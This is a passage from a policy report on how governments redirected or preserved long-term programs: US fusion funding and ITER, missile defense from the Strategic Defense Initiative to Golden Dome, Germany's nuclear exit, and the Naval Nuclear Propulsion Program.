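| Total | 790.0 | 805.7 | 755.3 |

ITER received about 30 percent of the fusion budget from 2020 to 2023. The request would cut its share to about 10 percent, which would pay for the most important American-built parts but include "no cash contribution." The department is also reassessing how ITER fits into US strategy, a review it had already announced in its 2026 request. The administration says ITER is over budget and wants to spend the savings on domestic fusion technology. In 2008, ITER's managers planned to create the first plasma in 2018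 and reach full power by 2024, but the reactor has done neither.

This is the clearest case in ITER's history of a new administration changing the US position soon after taking office. The 2006 agreement has not prevented the change, though the United States presumably still owes any contributions it skips, as it did in 2008.

Congress has not yet set fusion funding for fiscal year 2027. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) reports that the House appropriations bill would give fusion $800 million, close to the 2026 level, but would give the Office of Fusion nothing. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its energy bill on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year.

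The Department of Energy created the Office of Fusion in an internal reorganization in November 2025, so a later energy secretary could probably close it the same way. A bipartisan bill introduced in September 2026 would establish the office by statute and provide $10 billion for fusion, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren and Obernolte Lead Introduction of American Leadership in Fusion Act* (2026). Unless the bill itself appropriates that money, the amount will depend on later votes in Congress, as funding under the 1980 Act did.

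## US missile defense from the Strategic Defense Initiative to Golden Dome

The United States has paid for missile defense every year since the 1980s but has repeatedly changed its purpose. President Reagan wanted protection from a massive Soviet attack. Later governments narrowed the goal to stopping a few missiles from a country such as North Korea, and in 2025 President Trump widened it again to include Russia and China. The agency responsible was first called the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, became the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization in 1993, and has been the Missile Defense Agency since 2002. According to the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16*, Congress gave the agency at least $2.8 billion every year from 1986 to 2016.

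An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) burns its engines for about three to five minutes and usually releases its warheads soon afterward. The warheads coast through space for around 20 minutes and then reenter the atmosphere. A missile is easiest to see while its engines burn, but an interceptor has to be nearby to reach it in time. Interceptors have more time while the warheads coast, but the warheads may travel among decoys that are hard to tell apart from them.

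### How the goal changed

| Change | Threat named | Defense chosen | Dropped or reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983, Reagan | A large Soviet attack | Lasers and interceptors, many of them in space | Reliance on retaliation alone |
| 1991, George H. W. Bush | Accidental or limited attacks of up to 200 warheads | About 1,000 interceptors in space, others on the ground | The shield against a full Soviet attack |
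| 1993, Clinton | Shorter-range missiles in regional wars | Defenses for troops and allies | Interceptors in space |
| 1999, Congress and Clinton | A limited attack on US territory | A national system, based on the ground | Nothing major |
| 2001–02, George W. Bush | North Korea, Iran and Iraq | Interceptors in Alaska and California | The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty |
| 2009, Obama | Iran's short- and medium-range missiles | Smaller interceptors on ships, later in Romania and Poland | Ten large interceptors in Poland and a Czech radar |
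| 2025, Trump | Any air or missile attack, including from Russia and China | Several layers, including interceptors in space | Reliance on nuclear deterrence alone against Russia and China |

Reagan announced his goal of a defense against nuclear missiles in March 1983, but within four years the Pentagon was planning a first stage that would stop only part of a Soviet attack. Congress provided $14.7 billion of the $20 billion he requested for 1985 to 1989. By 1990 the leading design was Brilliant Pebbles, in which many small interceptors would each orbit in its own satellite and find targets with its own sensors. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) describes it as more or less the program under consideration today.

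Bush reduced the program's goal in January 1991, as the Soviet threat faded and Iraq was firing Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. One Scud killed 28 American soldiers the next month. In 1993, Clinton's first defense secretary, Les Aspin, gave priority to regional defenses, and the administration ended Brilliant Pebbles. The Democratic Congress made the deepest cut that year, providing $2.8 billion for 1994. Clinton had requested $3.8 billion, the same as the previous year's appropriation.

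Republicans won Congress in the next election and wanted a missile defense that covered the whole country. The Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-08* shows that over the next three budgets Congress gave the program $2.6 billion more than Clinton requested. Clinton had some reason to wait, because a 1995 US intelligence estimate, quoted in Spadilliero (2026), said North Korea was unlikely to become able to build an operational ICBM. But in August 1998 North Korea launched a three-stage rocket.

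The next year Congress passed a law, by 97 to 3 in the Senate, calling for a national defense against limited attack "as soon as is technologically possible." The law did not specify a date or a design. Clinton signed it, but in September 2000, two months after a failed test, he left the decision to deploy to his successor. *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, a guide by the Washington research institute CSIS, also describes this deferral.

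### Leaving the treaty and changing the European plan

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territories against ballistic missiles and from developing defenses based at sea, in the air or in space. They later agreed to limit themselves to one site each, with up to 100 interceptors. With defenses limited, each side could still retaliate, so neither would gain by attacking first or need more missiles to get through the other's defenses.

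George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. Trachtenberg (2025) explains in *Defending America* that Bush wanted to permit a limited defense against countries such as North Korea. Congress did not vote on the withdrawal, and a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by 32 House members who argued that it should have. Missile defense funding rose from $4.8 billion in 2001 to $7.8 billion in 2002, and in December 2002 Bush ordered deployment to begin by 2004. This change resulted more directly from a new president taking office than most of the other changes did, although Congress had prepared the way with the 1999 law and years of extra funding.

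Bush also planned to put ten interceptors in Poland by the early 2010s, with a radar in the Czech Republic, in case Iran built an ICBM. Obama replaced this plan in September 2009, his first year in office. His administration said that Iran's shorter-range missiles were advancing faster than its long-range ones, and that smaller interceptors could protect Europe sooner. Critics suspected a concession to Russia, which had objected to the Polish site. Party loyalty is a weak explanation for the change, because Robert Gates recommended both plans, first as Bush's defense secretary and then as Obama's.

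In 2013, after North Korean tests, Obama added 14 interceptors in Alaska. This restored the total of 44 that Bush had planned and Obama had earlier cut to 30. Obama also cancelled the last stage of the European plan, an interceptor intended to stop ICBMs, but later administrations kept the sites in Romania and Poland.

### The Airborne Laser and the Redesigned Kill Vehicle

The Airborne Laser was a Boeing 747 with a chemical laser in its nose. The aircraft was meant to circle near an enemy's launch sites and heat the side of a rising missile until it burst. The Air Force awarded the main contract in 1996 and hoped to shoot down a missile in 2002. The aircraft first shot one down in February 2010. The program had cost more than $5 billion by the time the Pentagon retired the aircraft in 2012.

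Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the planned second Airborne Laser aircraft in 2009 and turned the first into a research project. He told Congress that the laser needed to be 20 to 30 times more powerful, because with the existing laser the aircraft would have to fly inside Iran to hit missiles launched there. A working fleet would have needed 10 to 20 aircraft at about $1.5 billion each, before operating costs. The laser's short range was the reason for cancellation, though the change of president may have made it easier.

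The Pentagon cancelled the Redesigned Kill Vehicle in August 2019, under Trump, after spending about $1.2 billion on it. A kill vehicle is the part of an interceptor that separates from the rocket, steers toward a warhead and destroys it by collision. The Obama administration had begun the new design after failed tests of the existing ones. Trump strongly supported missile defense, so his election does not explain the cancellation. According to Defense Daily's *GAO Finds MDA Had Numerous Warnings About RKV Issues, Costs Tripled*, the Missile Defense Agency and its contractors had failed to deal with technical problems that experts inside and outside the program had repeatedly raised.

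The Pentagon replaced the project with a new rocket and kill vehicle, the Next Generation Interceptor. The goal stayed the same, but the restart delayed better interceptors by years. Defense Daily's *GAO Sees MDA Improvements But Still Wary Of NGI* reports that GAO still worried that past problems would recur.

### Spending and the test record

Congress appropriated $57.9 billion for the Missile Defense Agency's two predecessors from 1985 to 2001. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2022) puts the agency's funding since 2002 at more than $174 billion, which brings the total to about $232 billion, not adjusted for inflation. Funding has since run at roughly $10 billion a year, so the total had probably reached about $270 billion by the end of fiscal 2025.

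Higher totals cover more programs or adjust for inflation. In *US Expenditures on Ballistic Missile Defense Through Fiscal Year 2021*, von Hippel (2021) estimates $377 billion in 2020 dollars, including three large programs that began before the 1972 treaty. That total overstates the cost of defending US territory, because much of the spending since the 1980s went to regional systems such as THAAD, which shoots down shorter-range missiles.

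The 44 ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California are the main defense of that territory. In tests from 1999 to December 2023, they hit their targets in 12 of 20 attempts, counting a 2019 test with two interceptors as one. If each interceptor has a 60 percent chance of success and their failures are unrelated, firing four at one warhead gives a high chance of at least one hit:

1 − 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.97

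At four per warhead, 44 interceptors could engage 11 warheads. But interceptors built to the same design may fail for the same reason, so the real chance of stopping a warhead is probably lower than estimates that assume independent failures. The military also planned the intercept tests in advance and knew much about the targets. Lamb and Grego (2025), two physicists who assessed the program in *Golden Dome*, conclude that no US system has shown it can intercept even one warhead under the conditions expected in a nuclear attack.

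### Golden Dome

Trump ordered Golden Dome on January 27, 2025, a week after returning to office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), his order called for defending the country against "any foreign aerial attack," while the policy in the Pentagon's 2019 and 2022 reviews had relied on nuclear weapons to deter Russia and China. The 2019 review came from Trump's first administration. In May 2025 he said the system would cost $175 billion and should be fully operational before his term ended.

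The plan combines existing radars and interceptors with new satellites, a shared command network and interceptors in space. The space layer is the most expensive because satellites in low orbit keep moving, and only those near the launch site can reach a missile before its engines stop. Stein and colleagues explain how to estimate the number needed. Suppose a missile burns for 180 seconds, the defense takes 30 seconds to detect it and fire, and the interceptor flies at 4 kilometers a second. The interceptor's reach is then:

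4 × (180 − 30) = 600 kilometers

A circle of that radius covers about 1/450 of the Earth's surface, so keeping one interceptor within reach of one missile takes roughly 450 evenly spread satellites, with no spare in case of a miss. Concentrating their orbits over the most likely launch sites reduces the number somewhat, while faster-burning missiles increase it.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs* describes the CBO's assumed space layer as 7,800 satellites that could engage up to ten ICBMs launched at nearly the same time. Each satellite would cost $22 million and last five years, so the government would have to buy the whole set four times:

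7,800 × 4 × 22 million ≈ 686 billion dollars

Development and operations bring the space layer to $743 billion. Even without it, the CBO's system would cost almost $450 billion.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, estimated in a statement to the Senate that it would cost about $185 billion through 2035 (Guetlein, 2026). He says the CBO priced a different design based on older technology. The CBO agrees that it did not price the actual plan, which the Pentagon has kept secret, and its estimate also covers more years. But his lower estimate may be for a much less ambitious defense. In April he told a House subcommittee that space interceptors might be too expensive (Defense One, *Space-based missile defense may cost too much for Golden Dome*, 2026).

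In September 2026 he said the program was prioritizing defense against attacks by "rogue" nations and surprise strikes on US leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) calls this the first public account of how the Pentagon would realistically carry out Trump's order. The same administration had narrowed its immediate goal within two years. Twelve companies have passed ground tests for the space interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

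DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the Pentagon now wants a first usable capability by summer 2028 and the complete system in 2035. Two presidential elections will take place between those dates.

Golden Dome's funding is less secure than its schedule implies. Congress provided $24.4 billion in 2025 through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass some budget bills with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. For 2027 the Pentagon requested another $17.1 billion through reconciliation and only $398 million in regular appropriations. The Senate's Republican leader indicated in September that a second reconciliation bill was unlikely to provide the money. In November Senate appropriators proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget instead and demanded an independent cost estimate. They supported the program but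 said its reliance on one-time money threatened its success. Golden Dome officials said they had already committed all their earlier funding and were not worried about the temporary budget then in force. The White House still asked Congress to allow $5 billion more under that budget.

### Waste or a response to new threats

Critics see four decades of changing plans as an expensive failure. Senator Jeff Merkley wrote in a letter to the CBO that Reagan's program "collapsed under its own weight" and that Golden Dome could repeat its history (Merkley, 2025). Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Missing the Mark* (2026) reports that the US has spent more than $450 billion on missile defense since the 1960s without getting a reliable defense against ICBMs.

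The threats did change, though. Planning for a massive Soviet attack made less sense after 1991, and Iraq's Scud missiles gave Clinton a good reason to protect troops first. In 2017, long after the 1995 estimate had described it as unlikely, North Korea tested missiles able to reach the United States. The country also got useful defenses from its spending on regional systems. The agency's director told the House that these systems had saved thousands of lives in combat over the previous year (Collins 2026). He has an interest in saying so, but their use in war is better evidence than a planned test.

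George W. Bush's two-year deadline for deploying the ground-based interceptors explains their weakness better than changing goals do. The Pentagon exempted the Missile Defense Agency from its normal rules for setting requirements and installed interceptors before it had finished developing them, then spent years fixing them. Four presidents kept roughly the same goal for defending US territory from 2002 to 2024, yet the Heritage Foundation's *Ground-Based Interceptors 20 Years On*, which favors a larger defense, finds the capability largely unchanged since 2004.

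Space interceptors fit the critics' argument better, because the government stopped work on Brilliant Pebbles and is now paying to develop a similar system. But cheaper launches have since made the idea more practical, so thirty years of continuous work might have produced an obsolete design.

Some of the new threats may be responses to American defenses. When Vladimir Putin presented new weapons in 2018, he said Russia had built them because the United States left the 1972 treaty. Guetlein now lists one of them, a maneuvering glider called Avangard that is launched by an ICBM, among the reasons for Golden Dome. Russia might have built it anyway, and China has its own reasons for a larger arsenal. But a wider American defense gives both countries a reason to build more missiles, and those missiles would then justify expanding the defense further.

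### Why governments redirected the program

Missile defense is easier to redirect than a collider because it consists of many separate projects. A president can cancel a laser and move its money to ship-based interceptors without closing the agency or dismissing most of its contractors. Each new threat is also a reason to keep the remaining projects. Berry, Burden and Howell's figures exclude defense, so they don't measure how common this pattern is.

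Support in Congress has mattered as much as this flexibility. Republicans protected the program from Clinton's smaller budget requests, and after 1998 many Democrats accepted a limited national missile defense. A president who ended the program could be blamed if an attack came, while a poor test record seldom does as much political damage. Congress wrote the general goal into law but has kept changing the wording, so the law has supported the program without committing it to a particular design.

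Golden Dome is partly a new name for older work. Bloomberg Government's *Golden Dome Funds Hide in Fiscal 2026 Missile Defense Line Items* (2026) found dozens of new and existing projects in the 2026 appropriation, worth about $36 billion, with little mention of Golden Dome. The Senate's 2027 bill would move Golden Dome's money from separate accounts into two existing ones. A later president could then drop the name and the space interceptors while most of the other projects continued.

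## Germany's exit from nuclear power

Germany closed its last three nuclear reactors on April 15, 2023, after changing its law on reactor lifetimes four times in about twenty years. The most abrupt change, in 2011, came from the same chancellor and governing parties that had extended the reactors' lives a few months earlier.

In the United States, a president and Congress can block each other for years, as they did over the Clinch River reactor. In Germany, the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, elects the chancellor, so a new government normally has the majority to pass its laws. One party rarely wins enough seats to govern alone, so two or three parties negotiate a coalition agreement, and each can usually block what it did not agree to. A policy can therefore change quickly when all the partners agree, but it can also survive a change of chancellor if a party that supports it stays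 in government.

| Law | Governing parties | Effect on the reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Social Democrats, Greens | An average life of 32 years; no new reactors |
| 2010 | Christian Democrats, Free Democrats | Eight more years for seven reactors, 14 more for ten |
| 2011 | Christian Democrats, Free Democrats | Extension cancelled; eight closed at once, nine to close by the end of 2022 |
| 2022 | Social Democrats, Greens, Free Democrats | Three and a half more months for the last three |

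### The 2002 law and the 2010 extension

The Greens, founded in 1980, campaigned heavily against nuclear power, and the Chernobyl accident of 1986 turned many other Germans against it. In 1998 the party entered the federal government for the first time, as junior partner to the center-left Social Democrats. Two years later the coalition and the four large electricity companies agreed to phase out nuclear power, and the agreement became law in April 2002.

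The law banned new reactors and gave each existing one a fixed allowance of electricity it could still produce. According to *The nuclear phase-out in Germany*, a chronology by the federal office for nuclear waste (BASE), these allowances corresponded to an average reactor life of 32 years. A reactor had to close once it used up its allowance, but owners could transfer allowances between reactors, and the law set no closing dates. One reactor closed in 2003 and another in 2005, leaving 17.

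Angela Merkel, a Christian Democrat, became chancellor in 2005. Her party disliked the phase-out, but it governed with the Social Democrats for the next four years and left the law alone. After the 2009 election the pro-business Free Democrats replaced the Social Democrats, and in December 2010 the new coalition extended the reactors' lives. The Climate Bridge's *Germany's Nuclear Phaseout* gives the extension as eight years for seven reactors and 14 for the other ten, which agrees with the official average of about 12 years:

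(7 × 8 + 10 × 14) ÷ 17 ≈ 11.5 years

About 40,000 people protested in Berlin against the plan to extend reactor lifetimes. The government described nuclear power as a bridge to renewable energy and kept the ban on new reactors. The change in coalition partners explains the extension better than Merkel's own views do, because she had not extended reactor lifetimes in her first term.

### Fukushima

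On March 11, 2011, a tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted down. On March 14, Merkel's government announced a three-month moratorium. The seven oldest reactors, all in operation by 1980, went offline. An eighth was already off the grid, and none of the eight ever restarted. An ethics commission then advised that Germany could give up nuclear power within a decade. On June 30, the Bundestag voted by a large majority to cancel the extension and set fixed closing dates for the first time.

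The accident triggered this reversal, but it did not reveal a new danger in German reactors, as the Constitutional Court later noted. Merkel said the accident had changed her view of the risk because it had happened in a technologically advanced country. She also had an electoral reason to act. Baden-Württemberg, which her party had governed for almost 58 years, was to vote on March 27. Her party lost, and the Greens led the next state government. The moratorium began before the vote, so the defeat cannot have caused it, but the defeat probably made the extension much harder to bring back.

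The chancellor and the governing parties had stayed the same. Studies of the effects of a new president or majority, such as those by Lewis and by Berry, Burden and Howell, could not explain a reversal like this one.

### The gas crisis of 2022

Three of the remaining nine reactors closed between 2015 and 2019, and three more closed on December 31, 2021. The last three were due to close at the end of 2022. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany was getting 55 percent of its imported natural gas from Russia, according to *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022).

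The coalition now consisted of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats. The Greens were willing to keep two reactors in reserve, while the Free Democrats wanted all three to run into 2024. In October the chancellor, Olaf Scholz, a Social Democrat, used his authority over general policy to impose a compromise: all three could run until April 15, 2023, but only on the fuel they already had. The Bundestag approved it in November.

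*Postponing Germany's nuclear phase-out* uses models of the European electricity market to compare this decision with closure on the original date. The extra months cut gas-fired generation in Europe by 2.9 terawatt-hours and the average German electricity price by almost €9 per megawatt-hour.

The government kept the extension short and went ahead with the shutdown because the Greens would not accept a longer extension, and because running the reactors for years would have required new fuel that nobody had ordered. Public opinion does not explain the decision. A survey cited by Deschenes found 81 percent support for the phase-out in 2015, but a 2023 YouGov poll reported by Zimová (2026) in *German chancellor* found about two-thirds of Germans against the final shutdown. The questions differed, and many people may have accepted the phase-out while objecting to its timing.

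### What the state had to pay

Electricity companies challenged the 2011 law in the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled in December 2016. According to the court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), the law was not an expropriation, because it did not transfer the companies' property to the state or anyone else. The court also held that parliament could cancel the 2010 extension without paying for the lost electricity, about 12 years of output per reactor. This was because the companies had done nothing in return for the extension and had had only a few months to adapt to it.

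The court did find two violations of property rights. The law made no provision for losses on investments that some companies had made in their plants between December 8, 2010, when the extension passed, and March 16, 2011. Those companies had no reason to expect parliament to reverse itself before the next election. The law also set new closing dates that left two companies unable to use up their 2002 allowances. These allowances deserved more protection than the 2010 ones because they had compensated the owners for accepting limits on their reactors' lives.

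Parliament's first attempt at a remedy, a 2018 law, failed. Nuclear Engineering International put the compensation under the law at up to €1 billion. The law was to take effect only when the European Commission approved it or formally confirmed that approval was unnecessary, and the Commission had done neither. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) therefore held that the law had never come into force. It also found that the law would have been inadequate anyway, partly because it made companies try to sell their allowances to competitors without knowing what terms they would have to accept.

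In 2021 the government agreed to pay nuclear plant operators €2.428 billion. Clean Energy Wire's *German govt decides amended nuclear law, settles disputes with plant operators* lists €1.425 billion for Vattenfall, a Swedish state company, €880 million for RWE, €80 million for EnBW and €42.5 million for E.ON. In return, the companies dropped their lawsuits, including a case Vattenfall had taken to international arbitration in Washington, as The Independent reported.

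About €2.3 billion of this, or some 95 percent, compensated companies for unused electricity allowances they had negotiated in 2000. The remaining €130 million or so was for wasted investments, so very little of the money was for the withdrawn extension. The larger sum was avoidable because, as the court pointed out, parliament could have kept the same final date and spaced the closures so that each company could use its allowance. The state had to pay for the reversal, but not much, and nobody knew the amount until ten years after the decision.

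The companies won a separate case in 2017, when the court struck down a tax on nuclear fuel that had applied from 2011 to 2016. According to *Second Win For the Nuclear Industry in Germany Shatters Legal Design* (2017), a commentary on the ruling, the court denied the state the power to invent new kinds of tax. The ruling had little to do with the change of energy policy.

### One course or several reversals

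Germany arguably followed a single course from 2002, and only the 2010 extension departed from it. The dates support this view. The oldest reactors were running by 1980, so a 32-year life would have ended by about 2012. The newest started in 1989:

1989 + 32 = 2021

The 2011 law closed the oldest group of reactors in 2011 and scheduled the last closures for 2022. The 2002 allowances were set as amounts of electricity, so closure dates would have depended on how much each reactor ran, and some would have stayed open longer than the 2011 law allowed. For the country as a whole, though, the 2011 law came close to restoring the 2002 timetable.

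But the 2002 phase-out was less secure than it looks in retrospect. BASE acknowledges that it did not rest on "a sustainable political consensus." The Social Democrats have been in every federal government since 1998 except the one from 2009 to 2013, which passed the only long extension. Without Fukushima, the extension law would probably have stayed in force at least until the 2013 election, and some reactors might have run until 2036, the date given in Foro Nuclear's *Germany's nuclear shutdown mistake*. The phase-out had broad support in parliament only after the accident, when the Christian Democrats voted for it too.

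### Emissions, deaths and prices

The best-known estimate of the harm comes from *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha. They used hourly data from German power plants for 2010 to 2019 to train a machine learning model that predicted each plant's output from demand, fuel prices, renewable output and grid limits. By running the model with and without the closed reactors, they found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of that cost was the higher risk of death from air pollution. They concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to believe that the benefits of the phase-out exceeded its cost.

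An earlier version, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), estimated a cost of about $12 billion a year, which is above the published range. Its estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year, which World Nuclear News reported in *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*, may also be too high. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a later study that also used hourly generation data, estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths since 2011, or about 480 a year over 12 years, and 230 million metric tons of avoidable greenhouse gas emissions.

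These studies compare the phase-out with a scenario in which the reactors keep running. The 2002 law would have closed many of them during the same period, so part of the harm should be attributed to that law rather than to the 2011 reversal.

Researchers at Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar energy institute, give a more favorable account. Burger (2023), in *Half a year without nuclear power plants in Germany*, compared the six months after the final shutdown with the same months of 2015. Nuclear output was 40.2 TWh lower, wind and solar output was 37.2 TWh higher, and coal output had fallen by 73.8 TWh. On these figures, renewables almost replaced nuclear power while coal declined. But total output from these sources also fell:

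−40.2 + 37.2 − 73.8 = −76.8 TWh

Lower consumption and a shift from exporting electricity to importing it probably account for most of that gap. The comparison shows that Germany could manage without the reactors, but not how much more coal and gas the same wind and solar plants could have displaced if the reactors had stayed open. Fraunhofer ISE also notes that much of the power imported in the summer of 2023 was cheap renewable electricity from the Alps and Scandinavia. The final closures therefore probably did less harm per unit of lost power than those of 2011, after which coal replaced more of the lost power.

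The exit's effect on electricity prices is also hard to isolate. An official at the federal network agency called it "extremely small" in the first month, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Nuclear exit without notable effect on German power price in first month*. Agora Energiewende, a research group that supports the energy transition, reports that wholesale prices fell by another 18 percent in 2024. But prices were falling from the peak of a gas crisis, and that decline could easily hide the effect of losing three reactors. Liebensteiner, Ocker and Abuzayed (2024) tried to separate the causes statistically, using data from January 2015 to May 2023, and found that the nuclear exit pushed prices up while renewables pushed them down.

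### Whether the reactors could restart

Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, became chancellor in May 2025 in coalition with the Social Democrats. He has called the exit a serious mistake, and his energy minister, Katherina Reiche, called it "a huge mistake" in March 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *German energy minister calls nuclear phase-out 'huge mistake'*. But that same month Merz said it was irreversible. DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026) attributes his position partly to a lack of votes in the Bundestag. The Social Democrats oppose a return, so he would need votes from the far-right Alternative for Germany, with which he refuses to work. Merz's environment minister, the Social Democrat Carsten Schneider, said the phase-out had made Germany much safer, according to his ministry's *Statement by Federal Environment Minister Carsten Schneider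 on nuclear power* (2026).

In June 2026 a group of former plant managers disputed Merz's view of what is possible, writing to him that the most recently closed reactors could run again. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) describes the report behind their letter, which Radiant Energy Group, a consultancy, prepared with a German pro-nuclear association. According to the report, up to 14 reactors could return to service if dismantling stops and preparations begin in January 2027. This estimate is optimistic and comes from supporters of nuclear power. The operators have removed the fuel and partly dismantled some plants, and restarting the reactors would require a new law and new permits.

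Money may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. The managers themselves wrote that the present owners had no interest in restarting the reactors, though they thought other investors would be interested if the law changed. Reiche was more doubtful, saying in Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's new energy minister rules out return to conventional nuclear* that companies would need to trust the commitment "not just for one legislative period, but beyond," and that the industry doubted a favorable decision would last. The reversals of 2010 and 2011 give investors good reason for that doubt.

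Germany still took part in making nuclear fuel after the phase-out. In November 2026, taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* reported that the federal government wanted a stake in Urenco, a uranium enrichment company. E.ON and RWE own part of Urenco but no longer need its fuel, and the newspaper suggested that the government's motives might be partly military.

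## The US Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, usually called Naval Reactors, has developed and overseen the reactors in US warships since 1948. Fourteen presidents of both parties have kept its purpose and most of its working rules. At the end of 2025 its reactors powered 69 submarines and 12 aircraft carriers.

Hyman Rickover, a Navy engineering officer, ran the program for its first 34 years. The Navy sent him to the atomic laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1946 and made him head of a new nuclear power branch two years later. He also arranged to work for the Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled reactor research, so he could act for either agency. The first nuclear submarine, USS Nautilus, went to sea in 1955 with a reactor cooled by pressurized water. A second submarine tested liquid metal coolant, but water worked better at sea, and every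 later US design has used it.

### Rickover's methods

Rickover interviewed officer candidates himself. The current director, Admiral William Houston, told the Senate that he still interviews hundreds of them (Houston, 2026, *Statement of Admiral William Houston*). Those selected study theory for 24 weeks and then spend 24 weeks at a training reactor, according to the program's own overview (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025). Trainees must qualify on a working reactor before they first go to sea, and qualify again on each new ship. Officers must also pass an engineering examination that headquarters sets, and future captains take a further course there. Rickover wanted operators to know why a procedure worked, so that they could respond sensibly to the unexpected.

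The program looks for small mistakes before they combine into large ones. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026), written by program staff, defines a radiological deficiency as anything involving radiation that someone could have done better, including any departure from a written procedure. Technicians must stop work that could lead to one. More serious cases go to the director. As performance improved, the program began to classify smaller and smaller errors as incidents, so the number of incidents cannot show whether safety has improved.

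Inspection is independent of the people doing the work. One group supervises radioactive work in a shipyard and another keeps the exposure records. A resident government representative reports to the director in Washington rather than to the shipyard's managers, and headquarters also sends its own inspectors.

The reactors have wide safety margins. They are stable enough to cope with many disturbances before an operator acts, and the fuel can withstand battle shock. In 1967 the program limited each worker's radiation exposure to 5 rem a year, 27 years before that became the federal limit.

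Naval Reactors is also responsible for its reactors from design to disposal. Its Idaho laboratory examines used fuel to check the designers' predictions, and by the end of 2025 the program had shipped 145 emptied reactor compartments for burial in Washington State. Designers therefore have some reason to think about problems that will appear decades later. Rickover believed that people remained responsible for work they handed to others ("You may delegate it, but it is still with you"), and he wanted one identifiable person to answer for each task.

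### Keeping the methods after Rickover

For most of Rickover's career, the arrangement depended heavily on him. After he reached retirement age in the 1960s, he needed a new extension every two years, and his supporters in Congress helped him get each one. He retired in 1982, at 82, under pressure from Navy Secretary John Lehman, according to *Naval Nuclear Power*, an online history.

On February 1, 1982, Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 to preserve the program's "basic structure, policies, and practices." The order (text in Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*) puts one director in charge of the Navy's and the Department of Energy's parts of the program. The director must have technical experience in naval nuclear propulsion, can go directly to either department's secretary, and sets and enforces the program's reactor safety standards. The director also has a say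 in who operates and maintains the reactors.

The Secretaries of Energy and the Navy appoint the program's director for eight years, with the president's approval. They can shorten or extend the term only if both agree. This makes it harder for one department to remove a director who delays a ship for safety reasons. It protects the director much less against a president, who can choose both secretaries.

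A later president could have withdrawn the order, but in October 1984 Congress passed a law keeping it in force "until changed by law," as Justia's *2012 US Code* (2012) records. Congress kept the same protection when it moved the program into the new National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, according to OpenJurist's *50 USC 2406*. In December 2025 Congress repealed the section containing the 1984 provision and put an equivalent one in the part of the US Code that covers the armed forces, leaving the order itself unchanged.

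| Director | Years in office | President at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Kinnaird McKee | 1982–1988 | Reagan |
| Bruce DeMars | 1988–1996 | Reagan |
| Frank Bowman | 1996–2004 | Clinton |
| Kirkland Donald | 2004–2012 | George W. Bush |
| John Richardson | 2012–2015 | Obama |
| James Caldwell | 2015–2024 | Obama |
| William Houston | Since 2024 | Biden |

None of these directors took over during a new president's first year. Richardson left after three years to become Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's top officer, so directors do not always serve the full eight-year term. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed Lisa Franchetti, a later Chief of Naval Operations, to whom Houston reported. Houston was still approving the program's reports as director in May 2026.

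The order protects the program's structure but not its funding, which Congress has to approve every year. The Department of Energy (2025) requested $2.346 billion for its part of the work in fiscal 2026.

### The safety record

In December 2024 the program was operating 97 reactors and had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). By April 2026 its ships had traveled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026). The Navy has reported no reactor accident in that time.

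This is a very good record, but 7,600 reactor-years is not enough to show that the risk is negligible. When an event has never happened in a given number of trials, statisticians often estimate the highest plausible rate, at 95 percent confidence, by dividing three by that number:

3 ÷ 7,600 ≈ 0.0004 accidents per reactor-year

With 97 reactors, that would be about one accident every 26 years. The true rate may be far lower, but the absence of accidents alone cannot establish this.

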